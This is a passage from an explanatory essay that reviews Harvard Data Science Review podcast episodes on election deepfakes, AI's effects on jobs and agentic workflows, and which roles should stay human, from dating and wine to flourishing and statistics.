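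Minnesota has instead passed a law that penalizes deepfakes meant to influence an election. By September 2025 the law faced several court challenges, including one by X Corp., according to Moreno (2025), in *Minnesota's Deepfake Crackdown Foreshadows Legal Clashes*. The Washington Examiner's *Prosecutors busted the Biden deepfake without an AI law. That's the point* argues in its headline that older laws are enough. It refers to calls in early 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The case supports that argument less than the headline suggests, because although a regulator fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million under caller ID rules, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025.

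In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence on the 2024 elections and concluded that such fakes did not have the large effects people had predicted. (Felix Simon is a researcher, not the Secretary of State.) They found that traditional sources of influence mattered much more. This fits the idea of AI as an amplifier only if the amplification was fairly small.

But the review is mainly about who won, while the claims about 2020 attacked trust in the count. A fake video of ballot stuffing can damage that trust without changing any votes, since it can appear after the polls close and persuade the losing side that someone cheated. The Washington Examiner reports that the Los Angeles County registrar found that someone had used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting in California's June 2026 primary. It adds that election officials now worry more about fake evidence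 than about fake candidate advertisements.

Farid's own estimate is much larger. He told Info-Tech Research Group in an interview that "probably" more than half of the social media content that draws millions of views is now fake. That figure includes trolls and people who copy another influencer, not just AI-made content. He concludes that people shouldn't rely on social media for information, except for posts from established news organizations. This advice is easier to follow than learning to detect fakes by examining pixels, and it will still work when the fakes get better.

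### Jobs and agents

Meng predicted in 2023 that AI would replace some human jobs. The podcast's episode on work, dated 26 September 2025, had a more reassuring title, *AI Won't Take Your Job (But It Might Change It)* (Harvard Data Science Review, 2025). In it, Raffaella Sadun of Harvard Business School and Ben Waber, a visiting scientist at MIT, discussed "the myths of total automation", the skills and management that AI requires, and the need for each firm to run its own experiments.

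The usual argument for this view starts with the many tasks that make up a job. An accountant prepares tax returns, calls clients whose figures look odd and calms those who owe more than they expected. If software prepares the returns, she spends more of her day talking to clients. Firms also differ in their records, customers and staff, so a tool that saves time at one accounting firm may waste it at another. A firm therefore has good reason to experiment before reorganizing a department.

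The title is stronger than the argument supports, however. Suppose AI takes over 40% of the work shared by ten accountants. Nobody's job has disappeared entirely, but the firm could manage with six people. Whether it dismisses the other four depends on how many new clients it can find at a lower price, which nobody can predict from a list of tasks.

Agentic AI takes on longer stretches of work because it plans and carries out several steps toward a goal, while ordinary automation follows preset steps. A conventional program might send a reminder when an invoice has been unpaid for 30 days. An agent with the goal of getting the invoice paid might read the correspondence, notice that the customer had complained about a missing part, and order the part before writing to the customer.

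Dirk Hofmann and Ulla Kruhse-Lehtonen, who run the consulting firm DAIN Studios, discussed such systems in January 2026. According to Harvard Data Science Review (HDSR), they think outcomes matter more than outputs. For example, a payment reminder is an output, and the payment is the outcome. The title of their then-forthcoming HDSR article states that productivity gains of 2 to 10 times "demand radical workflow redesign".

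Speeding up one task without redesigning the process around it may save little time. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten hours, two for writing an assessment and eight waiting for managers to approve it. An agent that writes ten times as fast cuts the two hours to 12 minutes. The claim still takes 8 hours and 12 minutes, so the company handles it only about 1.2 times as fast. To double its speed, the company would have to shorten the wait for approval.

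But the managers may be there to catch wrong payments, and an agent that makes more assessments can make more mistakes. A company could first test the new workflow on a digital twin, a data-driven copy of a real system. Digital twins were the subject of the December 2025 episode, according to CastFox. Hofmann and Kruhse-Lehtonen sell advice on this kind of change and were promoting an online course on it with the Harvard Data Science Initiative, so the figure of 2 to 10 times needs independent evidence.

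*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub used AI agents to rebuild a program of more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, with one engineer, backed by a team, driving most of the work. That engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By that estimate the agents saved a very large amount of labor, but this doesn't show that jobs were lost, because GitHub might never have paid for the rewrite at the old price.

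### What should stay human

The guests in December 2024 were artists and designers, and the episode's description raises the question of whether machines can "truly cocreate" or only mirror people. The answer matters more in some fields than in others. The company of one guest, Nini Hu, uses machine learning to turn body measurements into custom bras. Its buyers want a good fit and have little reason to care whether the software was creative. Another guest, the duo DADABOTS, makes music with AI and, according to Harvard Data Science Review, set out to eliminate themselves from it. A listener who loves a song because the singer seems to have lived through it might feel cheated to learn that there was no singer.

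Dating raises the same problem more sharply. The February 2025 guests included Sean Kim of RIZZ, an app that helps people with their dating messages. According to Harvard Data Science Review, the episode was about whether such tools get people more dates and what they mean for long-term relationships. A witty message from an app could easily win someone a first date without helping the relationship last, because they have to talk without the app when they meet. A year later, two matchmakers discussed whether dating apps aim at lasting connection. They compete with the apps, but they have a point, because an app loses two paying customers whenever a couple stays together. Meng doesn't seem to have taken part in that episode, since the description lists the HDSR column editor Miguel Paredes as guest co-host.

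Meng co-hosted the November 2025 conversation with Eric LeVine, founder of the wine database CellarTracker. They talked about using AI to predict whether somebody will like a wine and finding a "digital wine twin", presumably a user with very similar taste. If two people have agreed about 50 bottles, one person's opinion of the 51st is a useful guide for the other. A wrong prediction means one disappointing bottle, so letting the software choose does little harm.

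The March 2026 episode is about whether AI helps people flourish. Noreen Herzfeld directs a program on spirituality and the environment at a Benedictine school of theology, and Tyler VanderWeele is an epidemiologist who heads Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. HDSR reports that they discussed whether AI might erode the capacities that make flourishing possible, the risk of replacing human company with artificial interaction, and the limits of AI in satisfying a longing for meaning.

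VanderWeele's *On the promotion of human flourishing* (2017) makes the worry easier to test by dividing flourishing into happiness, health, meaning, character and close relationships, with financial stability as a means of sustaining them. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening may become happier but stop calling his brother. A survey of his mood alone would record an improvement. For someone with no brother to call, the chatbot may be a gain, which is a reason to measure what it replaces before condemning it.

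Stephanie Dick, a historian at Simon Fraser University, was the guest in April 2026. According to HDSR, she cited early facial recognition and police databanks to argue that technical decisions are never purely technical, because they reflect assumptions about knowledge, people and power. An early facial recognition program, which Woodrow Bledsoe developed in the 1960s, needed a person to mark points such as the corners of the eyes on each photograph before the computer compared the distances between them. People also had to decide which points made a face recognizable and whose photographs to collect. Dick also traced the history of AI through three "acts" and disputed that today's systems are a clean break with the past.

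Dick's doubts about AGI differ from those of Steven Pinker, who thinks that intelligence always serves particular problems. She holds that intelligence is plural, embodied and relational. By this she means that there are many kinds, that they depend on having a body, and that they exist between people as well as inside them. The first claim doesn't rule out AGI, because one system could have many kinds of intelligence, but the other two are harder to dismiss. When a nurse notices that a patient is frightened, and the patient trusts her enough to admit it, she is using her presence and their relationship as well as her knowledge. An AI might pass every written nursing exam and still be unable to do this. But much intellectual work needs neither a body nor a personal relationship, and AI can have an enormous effect through that work alone, so her argument is more useful for showing what the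 word "general" leaves out than for predicting how far AI will go.

The August 2026 guests, Katie Malone and Jon Krohn, both host podcasts about data science. They described using AI for research, episode summaries, newsletters and animated video, and said where they deliberately keep humans in control. HDSR's description mentions authenticity, authorship and trust but doesn't list those places. Even summaries need checking. In Metacast's listing for the HDSR podcast, the apparently machine-written summary of the 2023 policing episode has "Comstat" instead of CompStat, the name of the New York system, probably because the two sound alike. A listener can work out that mistake, but it would be much harder to catch a summary that gave the police chief's opinion to the law professor.

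In October 2026 Radu Craiu, a statistician at the University of Toronto and the new editor of an HDSR column on the stories behind data science, discussed how AI is changing his profession. He argued that human judgment and statistical inference remain essential, and stressed asking the right question, knowing the limits of the data and learning from analyses that fail. Suppose a hospital's records show that patients on a new drug die more often. A good AI model would now probably point out that doctors may have given the drug to the sickest patients. But it could not know that one ward had stopped recording deaths after a software change unless somebody told it or the gap showed up in the records. A statistician might find out by talking to a nurse. This advantage comes more from access to people and places than from a human talent for statistics, so it will shrink if hospitals let AI agents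 ask the nurses.
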